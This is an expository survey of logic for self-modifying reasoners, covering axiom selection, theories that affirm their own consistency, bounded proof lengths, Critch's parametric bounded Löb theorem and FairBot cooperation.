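In that theory, a learner chooses a hypothesis from some family, and the capacity of the family is the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way. Hypotheses of the form "numbers above c are positive, the rest negative" have capacity 1, because they can label any single number either way, but none makes the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger one negative. A family that can fit every labelling of arbitrarily many examples has infinite capacity, and fitting the data is then no evidence that a hypothesis will predict anything. A classical theorem shows that, for yes-or-no predictions,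 learning from finitely many examples is guaranteed, whatever process generates them, exactly when the capacity is finite.

The 2025 paper applies this to agents that can change their own learning algorithms, representations or architectures. It shows that the guarantee survives if and only if a single fixed bound limits the capacity of every model family the agent's modifications can reach. If capacity can grow without limit, a series of changes, each of which the agent has good reason to make, can turn a learnable task into an unlearnable one. To prevent this, the paper proposes two gates. The agent makes a change only if it improves performance on held-out data by a sufficient margin and keeps capacity below a set limit. In the paper's numerical experiments, agents with both gates kept their ability to generalize, while agents that followed immediate utility could lose it.

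This result uses "unlearnable" in a worst-case sense. An agent that exceeds the limit is no longer guaranteed to learn, but it may still do so. Large neural networks, for example, can fit random labels, so their capacity is far greater than the theorem seems to allow, yet they often predict well on real data.

A reasoner that revises its axioms faces the equivalent danger of adding a new axiom for each awkward case. The resulting theory agrees with everything the reasoner has checked, but that agreement is no reason to trust it on the next case.

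### Judging axioms by their fruits

Gödel thought that an axiom's consequences could justify accepting it, though the failures so far might suggest otherwise. In his 1947 essay on Cantor's continuum problem, the question of how many real numbers there are, he argued that mathematicians could have good grounds for a new axiom even if it had no intrinsic plausibility. The axiom might have so many verifiable consequences, and provide such powerful methods for solving problems, that they would have to accept it much as physicists accept a well-established theory. Verifiable consequences, in his sense, include theorems that can be proved without the axiom but are much easier to prove with it.

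In *Believing the Axioms* (1988), the philosopher Penelope Maddy examined how set theorists argue for axioms. She distinguished *intrinsic* reasons, which appeal to what a set is, from *extrinsic* ones, which appeal to an axiom's consequences and usefulness. She found extrinsic reasons throughout set theory, including in the arguments for some axioms that mathematicians now take for granted. For example, when Ernst Zermelo defended the axiom of choice in 1908, he argued partly that it was self-evident and partly that mathematics needed it, and he listed results that nobody could prove without it.

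An axiom's consequences can be evidence for it, as the history of infinite games shows. In these games, two players take turns choosing numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set fixed in advance. The game is *determined* if one of the players has a winning strategy. In 1970 Donald Martin proved that a large class of these games are determined, using the axiom that a *measurable cardinal* exists. This is an infinite set so large that the usual axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, cannot prove there is one. The class included all games defined by Borel sets, which are sets built from intervals by simple operations. In 1975 he proved the result for Borel sets again, using only the usual axioms. If those axioms had instead refuted the result, they would also have shown that no measurable cardinal exists. The 1975 proof therefore confirmed what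 was in effect a prediction of the new axiom, one that could have turned out to be false.

Extrinsic reasons for an axiom are weaker when they only count its benefits. The axiom of constructibility, which restricts sets to those definable in a certain step-by-step way, settles the continuum problem and many other open questions, and it is consistent if the usual axioms are. Most set theorists still reject it because it rules out measurable cardinals and seems to them an arbitrary restriction on what sets there are.

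The number of proofs that an axiom shortens is an even worse measure, because ¬Con(PA) would score very well on it. For any sentence θ, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves "PA is inconsistent or θ" in a couple of lines. PA proves that sentence exactly when PA + Con(PA) proves θ. If some computable function limited how much longer PA's proofs could be, a program could decide whether θ is a theorem of PA + Con(PA) by searching all of PA's proofs up to that length. No program can do this for every θ, so for each computable function, the false axiom shortens some proof by more than that function allows. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published a more general version of this theorem in 1971.

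But no one is interested in the theorems whose proofs it shortens in this way. An agent that selected axioms by counting shortened proofs would reward something like EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic. Martin's result carries more weight because mathematicians cared about Borel games for other reasons, and because the usual axioms could have contradicted it. An agent judging axioms by their consequences would need a way to recognize when a result meets both conditions, and neither Gödel nor Maddy offers a procedure for this.

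## Which systems can affirm their own consistency, and what do they give up?

Passing tests does not show that an axiom is safe, so a reasoner might prefer axioms that prove their own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory cannot do this if it contains enough arithmetic, describes its own proofs in the standard way, and has axioms that a program can list. Logicians have built systems that affirm their own consistency by dropping one of these conditions or changing the definition of "consistent".

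### Weaker arithmetic

A theory can affirm its own consistency by having an axiom that states it. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "PA + S is consistent." Stephen Kleene noticed how to write such sentences and warned that adding one may make a theory inconsistent. PA + S proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, and S is false.

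Dan Willard spent more than 25 years looking for theories weak enough to stay consistent when they include an axiom asserting their own consistency. His paper *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) describes one whose language has addition, doubling, and functions whose values never exceed their inputs, such as subtraction and division rounded down. The language has no symbol for multiplication, but it can express that x × y = z. For positive numbers, this holds when z ÷ x is y and (z − 1) ÷ x is less than y. For example, 3 × 4 = 12 because 12 ÷ 3 is 4, while 11 ÷ 3 rounds down to 3. The theory proves that every two numbers have a sum, but not that every two have a product. Logicians say that addition is *provably total* in this theory and multiplication is not.

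Willard builds the theory on top of a stronger one, such as PA, using three kinds of axiom:

- elementary facts about the functions, which settle every statement that a bounded search could check
- for each sentence A of Turing's form ("every number passes a certain check"), the axiom "if some number codes a proof of A in PA, then A"
- a self-referring sentence, which states that these axioms and this sentence together never yield proofs of both a sentence of Turing's form and its negation.

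The second kind of axiom lets the theory prove all of PA's theorems of Turing's form, with small changes of notation. If A is 0 = 1, the axiom amounts to Con(PA), so the theory assumes PA's consistency from the start.

Building on another theory can remove a false axiom. Suppose an agent has adopted ¬Con(PA) and builds Willard's theory on PA + ¬Con(PA). The new theory inherits only theorems of Turing's form, which ¬Con(PA) does not have, so the agent loses that axiom. The agent also gains Con(PA), because the new theory has an axiom stating that PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, which implies Con(PA).

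### How close to ordinary arithmetic?

The proofs that the self-referring axiom describes are *semantic tableaux*. A tableau proof of A starts from not-A and breaks sentences into simpler parts, branching at each "or". It succeeds when every branch contains a sentence and its negation. Tableaux prove the same theorems as ordinary proofs, but they lack modus ponens and may be enormously longer.

This makes the theory's claim weaker than it looks, because an ordinary proof of a contradiction might correspond to a tableau so long that the theory could not prove that any number codes it. The theory proves that no two tableau proofs contradict each other, but not that it is consistent under ordinary proofs.

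Willard proved that the theory is consistent if the axioms it builds on are true. If it also proved that multiplication is total, the self-referring axiom would make it inconsistent. Willard explains this by how fast numbers grow. Squaring 2 repeatedly gives 4, 16, 256 and, after n steps, 2^(2^n), which has more than 2^n binary digits. A proof of about n steps can therefore show that a number large enough to code the proof exists, which a Gödel-style argument needs. Doubling 2 repeatedly gives only 2^(n+1) after n steps. That number has n + 2 binary digits, too few to code n steps if each step takes at least two.

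The theory can recover some multiplication. For any fixed k, it proves that any two numbers below 2^k have a product. Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, argues that such bounded statements are enough for many practical purposes. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that a generalized form of computer floating-point multiplication can also be total without causing a contradiction.

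The theory is just as sensitive to its method of proof. Suppose a tableau could assume "B or not B" for any sentence B. It could then split into two branches, put a proof of B under not-B, and put a proof of "if B, then A" under B. This imitates modus ponens while making the proof only slightly longer. Willard shows that the self-referring axiom then produces a contradiction if the base theory proves the usual laws of addition and multiplication. Assuming "B or not B" is safe when a bounded search can check B, but unsafe when B can be any sentence of the form "for every x there is a y", such as the claim that products always exist. Willard conjectured that it is safe for sentences with a single block of "for all" quantifiers, but he had not proved it.

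With ordinary proofs, the limit applies to much weaker theories. Work by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others shows that Gödel's theorem applies once a theory proves that every number has a successor, along with the basic laws of successor, addition and multiplication.

*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) presents a theory below this limit that proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs and needs no axiom that refers to itself. The theory proves that each individual hereditarily finite set (a set built from the empty set in finitely many steps) exists, but any finite selection of its axioms has a finite model. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, and a finite model has a largest number, so the theory can't prove that every number has a successor.

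A reasoner that doubts PA gains nothing from Willard's self-referring axiom, because an inconsistent theory could contain the same axiom. Willard acknowledges that he aims for a theory that can assume its own consistency without becoming inconsistent, rather than one that proves its consistency in the most demanding sense. The evidence for the theory's consistency comes from PA, which proves that if PA is consistent, so is the version of Willard's theory built on PA. A reasoner that already trusts PA could therefore adopt this theory and use the axiom about its own consistency in other proofs.

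### A different description of the same axioms

The trial-and-error reasoner that proves it will never accept 0 = 1 was adapted from a construction that Solomon Feferman published in 1960. Feferman kept PA, its rules and its ordinary proofs, and changed only the formula that describes its axioms. The usual formula says that x codes an axiom of PA. Feferman's adds a condition:

x codes an axiom of PA, and no contradiction follows from the axioms with codes up to x.

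If PA is consistent, both formulas pick out the same axioms. For each particular axiom, PA can prove that it meets the extra condition, because PA proves the consistency of any particular finite set of its own axioms.

PA proves Con*(PA), the consistency statement that uses Feferman's formula, by a short argument. Any proof from the axioms that satisfy the formula uses only finitely many of them, so one of those used has the largest code. Since that axiom satisfies the formula, no contradiction follows from the axioms up to and including it, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction.

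This argument uses no facts about PA's axioms, so it also works for an inconsistent theory. For example, the little theory of even numbers becomes inconsistent if we add "3 is even" and "5 is not even". If "5 is not even" has the largest code of the axioms that produce the contradiction, Feferman's condition excludes it and every axiom with a larger code. The remaining axioms are consistent, and PA proves the corresponding consistency statement, even though the full theory is inconsistent.

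As with the trial-and-error reasoner, a proof of Con*(PA) is uninformative because the claim that none of PA's axioms is ever excluded is equivalent to Con(PA).

Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to Con*(PA) because the theorem requires the axioms to be described so that a finite check can confirm that something is an axiom. Feferman's description adds the condition that no number codes a certain kind of proof, which no finite check can confirm in general. The resulting provability predicate fails the third derivability condition, as "recurring" does.

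### One statement for each proof

Sergei Artemov keeps both PA and its standard description, but he replaces the single sentence Con(PA) with a *scheme* of infinitely many sentences, one for each number n:

n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.

Artemov first proposed expressing the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA) as a series of sentences in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). For each number n, the series includes the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA." Logicians have long known that PA proves each sentence by checking n. Artemov added a uniform method for proving them and a proof in PA that the method always works.

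A simpler example is T(ω), which adds Con(T(n)) to PA for every finite stage T(n). Any proof D in T(ω) uses finitely many axioms, so it is a proof in some T(n). Since Con(T(n)) is an axiom of T(ω), T(ω) can prove that D does not end in 0 = 1. In 2021, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked Artemov what was wrong with this argument, given that T(ω) does not prove Con(T(ω)). In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) answers that nothing is wrong, because the argument produces a separate proof for each D but does not prove Con(T(ω)), the single sentence about every D.

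He calls this kind of argument a *selector proof*. It has two finite parts. The *selector* is a program s that takes n and returns a proof of the nth sentence in the scheme. The *verifier* is an ordinary proof that the selector never fails. If C(x) is the sentence "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", the verifier for PA proves

for every x, s(x) codes a proof in PA of C(x).

The selector for PA takes a proof D and does the following:

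1. It finds a number n that limits how many times "for all" and "there is" alternate in the formulas of D.
2. It writes down a truth predicate for formulas within that limit. Tarski's theorem rules out one truth predicate for the whole language of arithmetic, but it allows a separate one for each limit.
3. It goes through D and proves that, by this predicate, the axioms in D are true and the rules of inference preserve truth.
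4. It proves that 0 = 1 is not true by the same predicate, and concludes that 0 = 1 does not occur in D.

The truth predicate depends on the limit D, so no single predicate covers every D. But a program can construct all of them, and PA can prove that the program succeeds.

Artemov argues that mathematicians already accept selector proofs. PA has no truth predicate, so it cannot state "every sentence A is equivalent to not-not-A" as a single sentence. Mathematicians still say that PA proves this law, because there is a recipe for proving each instance. He concludes that anyone who accepts such recipes should also accept his proof of consistency. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) says that his proof refutes the common claim that no consistency proof for a system can be formalized in that system. He also says that the scheme is closer than Con(PA) to David Hilbert's original idea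 of consistency, which concerned actual finite proofs. Con(PA) is a stronger claim because its "for all" also covers the extra "numbers" in unusual models of PA.

He does not dispute Gödel's theorem, and he specifies which selector proofs it rules out. If a selector used only a fixed finite set of PA's axioms, and PA could prove this, then PA would prove Con(PA), because PA can prove, for any particular finite set of its axioms, that what follows from them is true. A selector proof of PA's consistency therefore has to use more and more axioms as D becomes more complex.

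### What the critics say

Several people on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list objected to the proposal. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, thought that logicians had long known about this kind of thing, and compared it with an earlier argument by Michael Detlefsen based on Rosser predicates. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* called the notion very weak and comparable to Rosser consistency, which PA proves without showing that PA is free of contradictions. Artemov replied that he had rejected that notion himself and that his real proposal was different. In a follow-up, Riki answered that Artemov's argument was just an informal version of the formal proof the critics had discussed.

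A much simpler selector supports the critics. Given x, it checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the check as a proof of C(x). If so, it extends that proof by deriving C(x) from 0 = 1. PA can verify that this selector always returns a proof of C(x), but it would do so even if PA were inconsistent.

Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, proves a general result that explains why. Let F be a property that a program can check. A theory T has a selector proof that every number has F exactly when T proves

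if T is consistent, then every number has F.

Suppose T proves this conditional, and take any number x. If x has F, T can prove it by checking. If x lacks F, the conditional implies that T is inconsistent, so T proves everything, including that x has F. Conversely, suppose T proves that, for every number x, it has a proof that x has F. If some x lacked F, T would also prove that x lacks F, so T would be inconsistent. Both arguments can be carried out in T.

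When T is PA and F is "does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", the conditional is "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which PA can prove without a selector.

Artemov accepts that the simple selector meets the formal definition, but he does not count it as a proof of consistency. He requires the selector to formalize an informal argument that a mathematician would accept as showing that D contains no contradiction. He thinks his truth predicates do this and the simple selector does not. He points out that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also depends on an informal judgement, because logicians have to decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's version does not.

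This is a fair reply to the charge that the proof is only a formal trick. But it doesn't give an agent a useful test for whether to trust a new theory, because every extension of PA whose axioms a program can list has a selector proof of its own consistency. PA + ¬Con(PA) has one, even though it also proves the single sentence stating that it is inconsistent. Even an inconsistent extension formally has one, so only the informal argument could distinguish it from the others. Artemov writes that the value of such a proof in a theory T "depends on how much trust we invest into T itself".

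Selector proofs are more informative when one theory is used to prove the consistency of another. By Gadsby's theorem, T has a selector proof of the consistency of W exactly when T proves that if T is consistent, so is W. PA therefore has one for PA + slow consistency, which adds a weakened form of Con(PA). It has none for PA + Con(PA), because PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency. An agent reasoning in PA can use selector proofs to show that some additions are as safe as its present axioms, but it can't show this for Con(PA).

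### Knowing one's program or one's truthfulness

The systems discussed so far express consistency in the language of arithmetic or set theory. A machine could instead have a separate symbol, K, for its own knowledge, with KA read as "I know A". Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, treats a machine's knowledge as the list of sentences that its program outputs. The machine knows the laws of logic, the axioms of PA, and whatever follows from its knowledge by modus ponens. It also knows that its knowledge has these features. Everything it knows is true.

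Alexander then considers two further kinds of self-knowledge. A machine *knows its own truthfulness* if it knows KA → A for every sentence A. It *knows its own program* if there is a particular program e such that, for every A, the machine knows that KA holds exactly when e outputs A. William Reinhardt had shown in 1986 that no machine of this sort can have both. Alexander's version of the proof supposes that a machine does:

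1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "program e never outputs D".
2. The machine knows that e outputs exactly what it knows, so it knows that D is equivalent to ¬KD.
3. The machine can then reason that if D were false, it would know D, and D would be true, because everything it knows is true. So D is true.
4. The machine knows all the premises of this argument, so it knows D.
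5. Program e therefore outputs D, which makes D false. The machine knows a falsehood, contrary to the assumption that everything it knows is true.

A machine can know that it is truthful without knowing which program it is, or the reverse. Alexander builds the first kind of machine by taking the assumptions about knowledge as axioms, including KA → A for every A, and letting the machine know exactly what follows from them. This machine knows that if it knew 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 would be true. It therefore knows that it does not know 0 = 1, which is a way of affirming its own consistency. Gödel's theorem does not prevent this, because K is a basic symbol and not a formula about proofs. The diagonal lemma produces sentences about what various programs output, but the machine does not know which program is its own.

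Alexander constructs a machine that knows its own program. He uses Kleene's recursion theorem to obtain a program e that outputs the consequences of a list of axioms, some of which mention e. The list omits KA → A, which says that if the machine knows A, then A is true. Everything this machine knows is true, but it does not know that in general. It can translate "I do not know 0 = 1" into a statement about the output of e, which Gödel's theorem prevents it from proving.

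In 2000, Timothy Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture that a truthful machine can know both that it is truthful and that it is a machine. The more exact limit is that it can't know which machine it is.

An agent that rewrites itself normally has to know which program it is changing, so if its knowledge meets Alexander's conditions, it must give up the general principle that whatever it knows is true.

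### Giving up knowledge of one's own knowledge

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, tries to keep the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. He points out that standard logics of knowledge include both this principle and *positive introspection* (KA → KKA), which says that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. Positive introspection corresponds to the third derivability condition, so if the agent can also form self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem applies to K. The agent then knows every sentence, because it knows KA → A for every A. Standard logics of belief have a similar problem, because they assume that an agent never believes a contradiction, and Löb's theorem implies that it does.

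Ahrenbach proposes two logics, which he calls *Löb-safe*, that give up positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. They keep the axiom KA → A, and their agents have consistent beliefs. They instead use weaker links between belief and knowledge. In one logic, an agent that believes A does not believe that it fails to know A, while in the other, it does not *know* that it fails to know A. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem is not derivable in either logic.

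However, Reinhardt's argument does not use positive introspection. Suppose an agent can prove D ↔ ¬KD, where D is the sentence "I do not know this sentence."

1. If the agent knew D, D would be true, and so the agent would not know D. It therefore does not know D.
2. That is what D states, so D is true, and the agent has proved it.
3. Both logics include the rule that an agent knows whatever it can prove. The agent therefore knows D, which contradicts step 1.

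Richard Montague published a general form of this result in 1963. Ahrenbach wants his logics to apply to agents that can reason about self-referring sentences, and he gives an example about belief. Giving up positive introspection blocks Löb's theorem, but it does not make the logics safe for those agents. They can avoid the contradiction if sentences like D are excluded, as in the machine that does not know its own program, or if the agent cannot know KA → A in general, as in the machine that knows its own program.

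### Comparing the systems

An affirmation of consistency gives a reasoner independent assurance only if an inconsistent system would have been less likely to produce it. The last column of the table applies this standard.

| System | What it affirms | What it gives up | Does a reasoner gain assurance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willard's theory, built on PA | No two tableaux from its axioms prove a sentence of Turing's form and its negation | Proof that multiplication is total; ordinary proofs in the consistency statement | Not from the axiom itself, but a reasoner that trusts PA can prove the theory consistent |
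| Pakhomov's set theory | Its own consistency, for ordinary proofs | Proof that every number has a successor | Little, since an inconsistent theory would also prove this |
| Feferman's version of PA | The consistency of the axioms that satisfy his formula | A description of the axioms that a finite check can confirm | No, since PA proves the same of inconsistent theories |
| Artemov's scheme | For each number, that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1 | A single sentence covering all proofs | None beyond the trust already placed in PA |
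| Alexander's machine that knows its truthfulness | Whatever it knows is true | Knowledge of which program it is | No, because its truthfulness is one of its axioms |
| Alexander's machine that knows its program | Which program produces its knowledge | General knowledge that what it knows is true | No, because it does not affirm its consistency |
| Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics | Knowledge is true and beliefs are consistent | Positive introspection | No, and "I do not know this sentence" makes them inconsistent |

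## What changes when proofs and computing time are limited?

An agent with finite memory can only write proofs up to a certain length, so it might settle for knowing that its axioms lead to no contradiction within that length. For a theory T and a number n, let Con(T, n) be the sentence "no proof in T with at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1". Con(T) is the statement that Con(T, n) holds for every n.

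A consistent T can prove these bounded statements despite Gödel's second theorem, because there are only finitely many strings of up to n symbols and T can check that none of them is a proof of 0 = 1. But the number of strings grows exponentially with n, as *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) points out. Even with only two kinds of symbol, there would be more than 10^301 strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and no computer could store a proof that dealt with them one at a time.

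### How short can the proof be?

In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T has much shorter proofs of Con(T, n), of length at most polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. He also proved that every proof of Con(T, n) in T has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. Pudlák (2016) explains in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* how the proof of this bound adapts Gödel's argument. For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence D(n) that is equivalent in T to "D(n) has no proof in T with at most n symbols".

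1. If D(n) had a proof that short, T could check it and so refute D(n), which would make T inconsistent. In a consistent T, D(n) is therefore true, and all its proofs have more than n symbols.
2. Writing out the check of an n-symbol proof takes a number of symbols that is polynomial in n. Suppose it takes about n³. Then an n-symbol proof of D(n) would lead to a contradiction in T with about n³ symbols.
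3. T has a short proof of step 2, so it has a short proof that Con(T, n³) implies D(n).
4. A proof of Con(T, n³) therefore needs nearly n symbols, since otherwise it would give a proof of D(n) that is too short. In other words, Con(T, m) needs at least about the cube root of m.

Pudlák later raised the lower bound to roughly n/(log n)² for proof systems that can name an object once they have proved it exists.

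Pudlák also answered Friedman's question in 1986 by showing that PA, the usual set theory and many theories with finitely many axioms have proofs of Con(T, n) whose length is polynomial in n. A proof with n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, so T can use a truth predicate for those formulas. Artemov's selector also uses such a predicate, but for a single given proof, while Pudlák's argument covers all proofs of up to n symbols at once.

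Con(T, n) states that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. A polynomial-length proof of Con(T, n) in T provides less assurance than checking every string of up to n symbols. If T had a contradiction that short, the check would find it, but the contradiction would also give a proof of Con(T, n) in only slightly more than n symbols. An agent that doubts T therefore learns little from finding a polynomial-length proof.

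Friedman's lower bound gives another proof of Gödel's second theorem. If T proved Con(T), it could derive Con(T, n) by substituting n, and the proof would take only about log n symbols because n is written in binary. For large n this is less than the lower bound of n^ε, so a consistent T cannot prove Con(T).

### Bounded consistency for a stronger theory

An agent considering a new axiom needs to know whether the resulting stronger theory is consistent. In 1986 Pudlák asked whether T has polynomial-length proofs of Con(T + Con(T), n), and he expects the answer to be no. He conjectures more generally that if T proves Con(S), then S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, n). A weaker conjecture is that for every S there is some consistent T such that S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, n).

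Jan Krajíček and Pudlák proved that the weaker conjecture is equivalent to the statement that no propositional proof system is length-optimal. A *tautology* is a formula, built with "and", "or" and "not", that is true whichever of its basic statements are true. A *propositional proof system* is a method of proof that can prove exactly the tautologies and whose proofs a computer can check in time polynomial in their length. A system is *length-optimal* if its shortest proofs are never more than polynomially longer than those of any other system. One propositional proof system accepts a PA proof of "this formula is a tautology" as a proof of the formula. Replacing PA with a stronger theory gives another system, which may have shorter proofs of some tautologies.

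A proof system with polynomial-length proofs of every tautology would be length-optimal, so the conjecture implies that no such system exists, which is equivalent to NP ≠ coNP. This in turn implies P ≠ NP, so proving the conjecture would settle the best-known open problem in computer science. The mailing-list post *Polynomial Consistency Proofs* describes the main question as wide open.

Some unprovable axioms have short bounded consistency proofs. Pavel Hrubeš showed this for any theory S that has finitely many axioms and can encode finite sequences. For every consistent extension T of S, there is a true sentence φ of Turing's form that T does not prove, even though S has polynomial-length proofs of Con(S + φ, n). The sentence φ is self-referential, like Rosser's.

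Freund and Pakhomov found a more natural example in slow consistency, the weakened form of Con(PA) that depends on an extremely fast-growing function. A weak arithmetic proves that if this function has a value at n, then PA + slow consistency has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. PA cannot prove that the function has a value at every n, but it can prove this for any particular n, and the proof has length polynomial in n because it uses transfinite induction instead of computing the value. Freund and Pakhomov show that this method fails for PA + Con(PA), so it does not refute Pudlák's conjecture.

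PA also has polynomial-length proofs that adding the false axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA yields no contradiction of n or fewer symbols. Such a contradiction would give a polynomial-length proof of Con(PA) in PA, which Gödel's argument would convert into a polynomial-length contradiction in PA. PA can prove this implication once, for all n, and combine it with Pudlák's proofs of PA's own bounded consistency. If Pudlák is right about Con(PA), an agent that accepted an axiom only when PA had polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency would accept the false axiom and reject the true axiom Con(PA). An agent that adopted only theories that PA interprets would make the same mistake.

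### Löb's theorem with a budget

Let □ₖA be the statement that A has a proof in T with at most k characters. For any particular A and k, T proves □ₖA → A, because either A has such a proof or T can check that it does not. Löb's theorem therefore does not prevent an agent from trusting proofs up to a fixed length. The theorem becomes an obstacle again when the agent wants a single proof that covers every k.

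Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable budget. Suppose T proves that

for every k, if p(k) has a proof with at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

If f grows fast enough, T also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

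How fast f must grow depends on the *proof expansion function*, E. If A has a proof with m characters, T can prove that such a proof exists using at most E(m) characters. The theorem requires f(k) to outgrow E(c log k) for every constant c. The logarithm appears because writing k takes about log k characters. Critch expects E(m) to be roughly proportional to m in practical proof systems, in which case any budget that outgrows log k is enough.

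The proof follows Löb's but keeps track of proof lengths. It uses a smaller budget g(k), which grows faster than log k but slowly enough that f(k) grows faster than E(g(k)).

1. By a version of the diagonal lemma, there is a formula ψ(k) such that T proves, for every k, that ψ(k) is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof with at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof that short. T can then prove that it does, in at most E(g(k)) characters.
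3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of p(k) with about g(k) + E(g(k)) characters, plus a multiple of log k. For large k, this is within the budget f(k).
4. By assumption, p(k) then holds. T has now proved, for all large k, that if ψ(k) has a proof within g(k), then p(k). This is equivalent to ψ(k).
5. Step 4 gives one proof of ψ(k) for all large k. Substituting a particular k adds only a multiple of log k to its length, so for large k, ψ(k) has a proof within g(k).
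6. By step 4, p(k) holds for all large k.

For example, let f(k) = k, g(k) = √k and E(m) = 10m. When k is 10,000, the proof in step 3 has about 1,100 characters plus a multiple of log k, which is well below the limit of 10,000.

### A program that looks for proofs about itself

Critch applies the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Here the players are programs that can read each other's code. One program, FairBotₖ, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, searching every proof of at most k characters. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

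When FairBotₖ plays against a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch reports that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked initially gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

Let p(k) be the statement that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBotₖ will find it and cooperate. T can prove this for every k from the program's code, so the theorem's assumption holds with f(k) = k. If E grows slowly enough, both copies therefore cooperate for every large k. Their searches succeed because T has a single proof that covers every large k, and applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k characters.

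FairBot can cooperate with opponents whose code differs from its own. An earlier program by Moshe Tennenholtz cooperated only with opponents whose code was identical to its own, so adding a comment to one copy would have made both defect. Critch proves that a wide class of differently written programs cooperate with each other if each one cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate.

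His theorem limits the length of proofs but not the time needed to find them, and it gives no numerical estimate of the threshold. A program that tried every string in order could not finish searching strings of even 1,000 characters, so a practical FairBot would need a better way to find the proof.

### Why a budget does not remove the obstacle

Löb's theorem helps FairBot, but it still prevents an agent from trusting its own proofs in general. To see this in the bounded version of the theorem, let p(k) be 0 = 1 for every k. The assumption is then that T proves that, for every k, no proof of 0 = 1 has at most f(k) characters. Since f grows without limit, this amounts to T proving Con(T), and it follows from the theorem that T also proves 0 = 1.

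A slower-growing budget does not help much. If p(k) contains the number k and f(k) is too small to write k, then p(k) has no proof within the budget. T can then easily prove the assumption, but this only lets the agent trust proofs that do not exist. If E(m) is proportional to m, the theorem applies to any budget that grows faster than the length of k.

An agent can instead prove □ₖA → A for one fixed k, but this proof uses some of the symbols the agent can write. If a proof of Con(T, n) took n² symbols, for example, an agent that could write a million symbols could prove that T has no proof of a contradiction that is 1,000 symbols or shorter. If the agent gained more memory, it would need a new proof to cover the longer proofs it could then write.

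Ahrenbach describes Critch's approach as embracing Löb's theorem. The approach works because Critch never assumes the general principle that whatever is provable is true. Ahrenbach's own logics are designed to keep that principle, and he leaves open whether agents using them would cooperate.

### New axioms that shorten old proofs

A limited budget also gives an agent a reason to change its axioms. Suppose it wants to prove Con(PA, 2^1000). In PA + Con(PA), the proof is short because the agent can substitute 2^1000, which has 1,001 binary digits, into the new axiom. PA proves it too, but Urquhart (2018), answering a question about a statement of this kind in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, cites Pudlák's lower bound of n/(log n)² on the length of the proof. For n = 2^1000, this is about 10^295 symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

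That figure omits the bound's unspecified constant factor. The mailing-list post *Goedel's Second*, which returns to the 1979 work, describes the concrete numbers as rather unclear for the formal systems closest to mathematical practice.

In 1936, Gödel announced the first theorem about how much proofs can shorten in a stronger system. He compared ordinary arithmetic with systems that also quantify over sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on. For any given computable function, each system has theorems whose proofs shorten in the next system by more than that function allows. Gödel measured a proof's length in lines, not symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) contains the first publicly known proof of his claim.

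D(n) gives a simple example of speed-up. Let n be a googolplex, or 10^(10^100), which PA can name briefly using exponentiation. D(n) states that D(n) itself has no proof in PA with at most a googolplex of symbols. PA can prove D(n) by checking every string up to that length, but all its proofs have more than that many symbols. PA + Con(PA) has a much shorter proof. If D(n) had a proof in PA within the limit, PA would also refute D(n), which would contradict Con(PA). Because this argument doesn't require checking any strings, its length barely depends on n.

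Adding a theorem as an axiom can also shorten proofs, but only by a limited amount. If A has a proof with k symbols, adding A as an axiom shortens other proofs by at most about k symbols, because one can always put the proof of A back at the beginning. There is no such limit for an axiom that PA can't prove. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971) proved in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* that every such axiom, true or false, can shorten proofs as much as ¬Con(PA) does.

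An unbounded reasoner would gain nothing from these shorter proofs, because it would eventually find the long ones. It would add Con(PA) only to prove theorems that PA cannot. A bounded reasoner may also need the axiom for theorems that PA can prove, and it may be unable to tell which ones those are. *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms* (2014) shows, for two fragments of PA, that no algorithm can decide whether a theorem of the stronger theory already has a proof in the weaker one.

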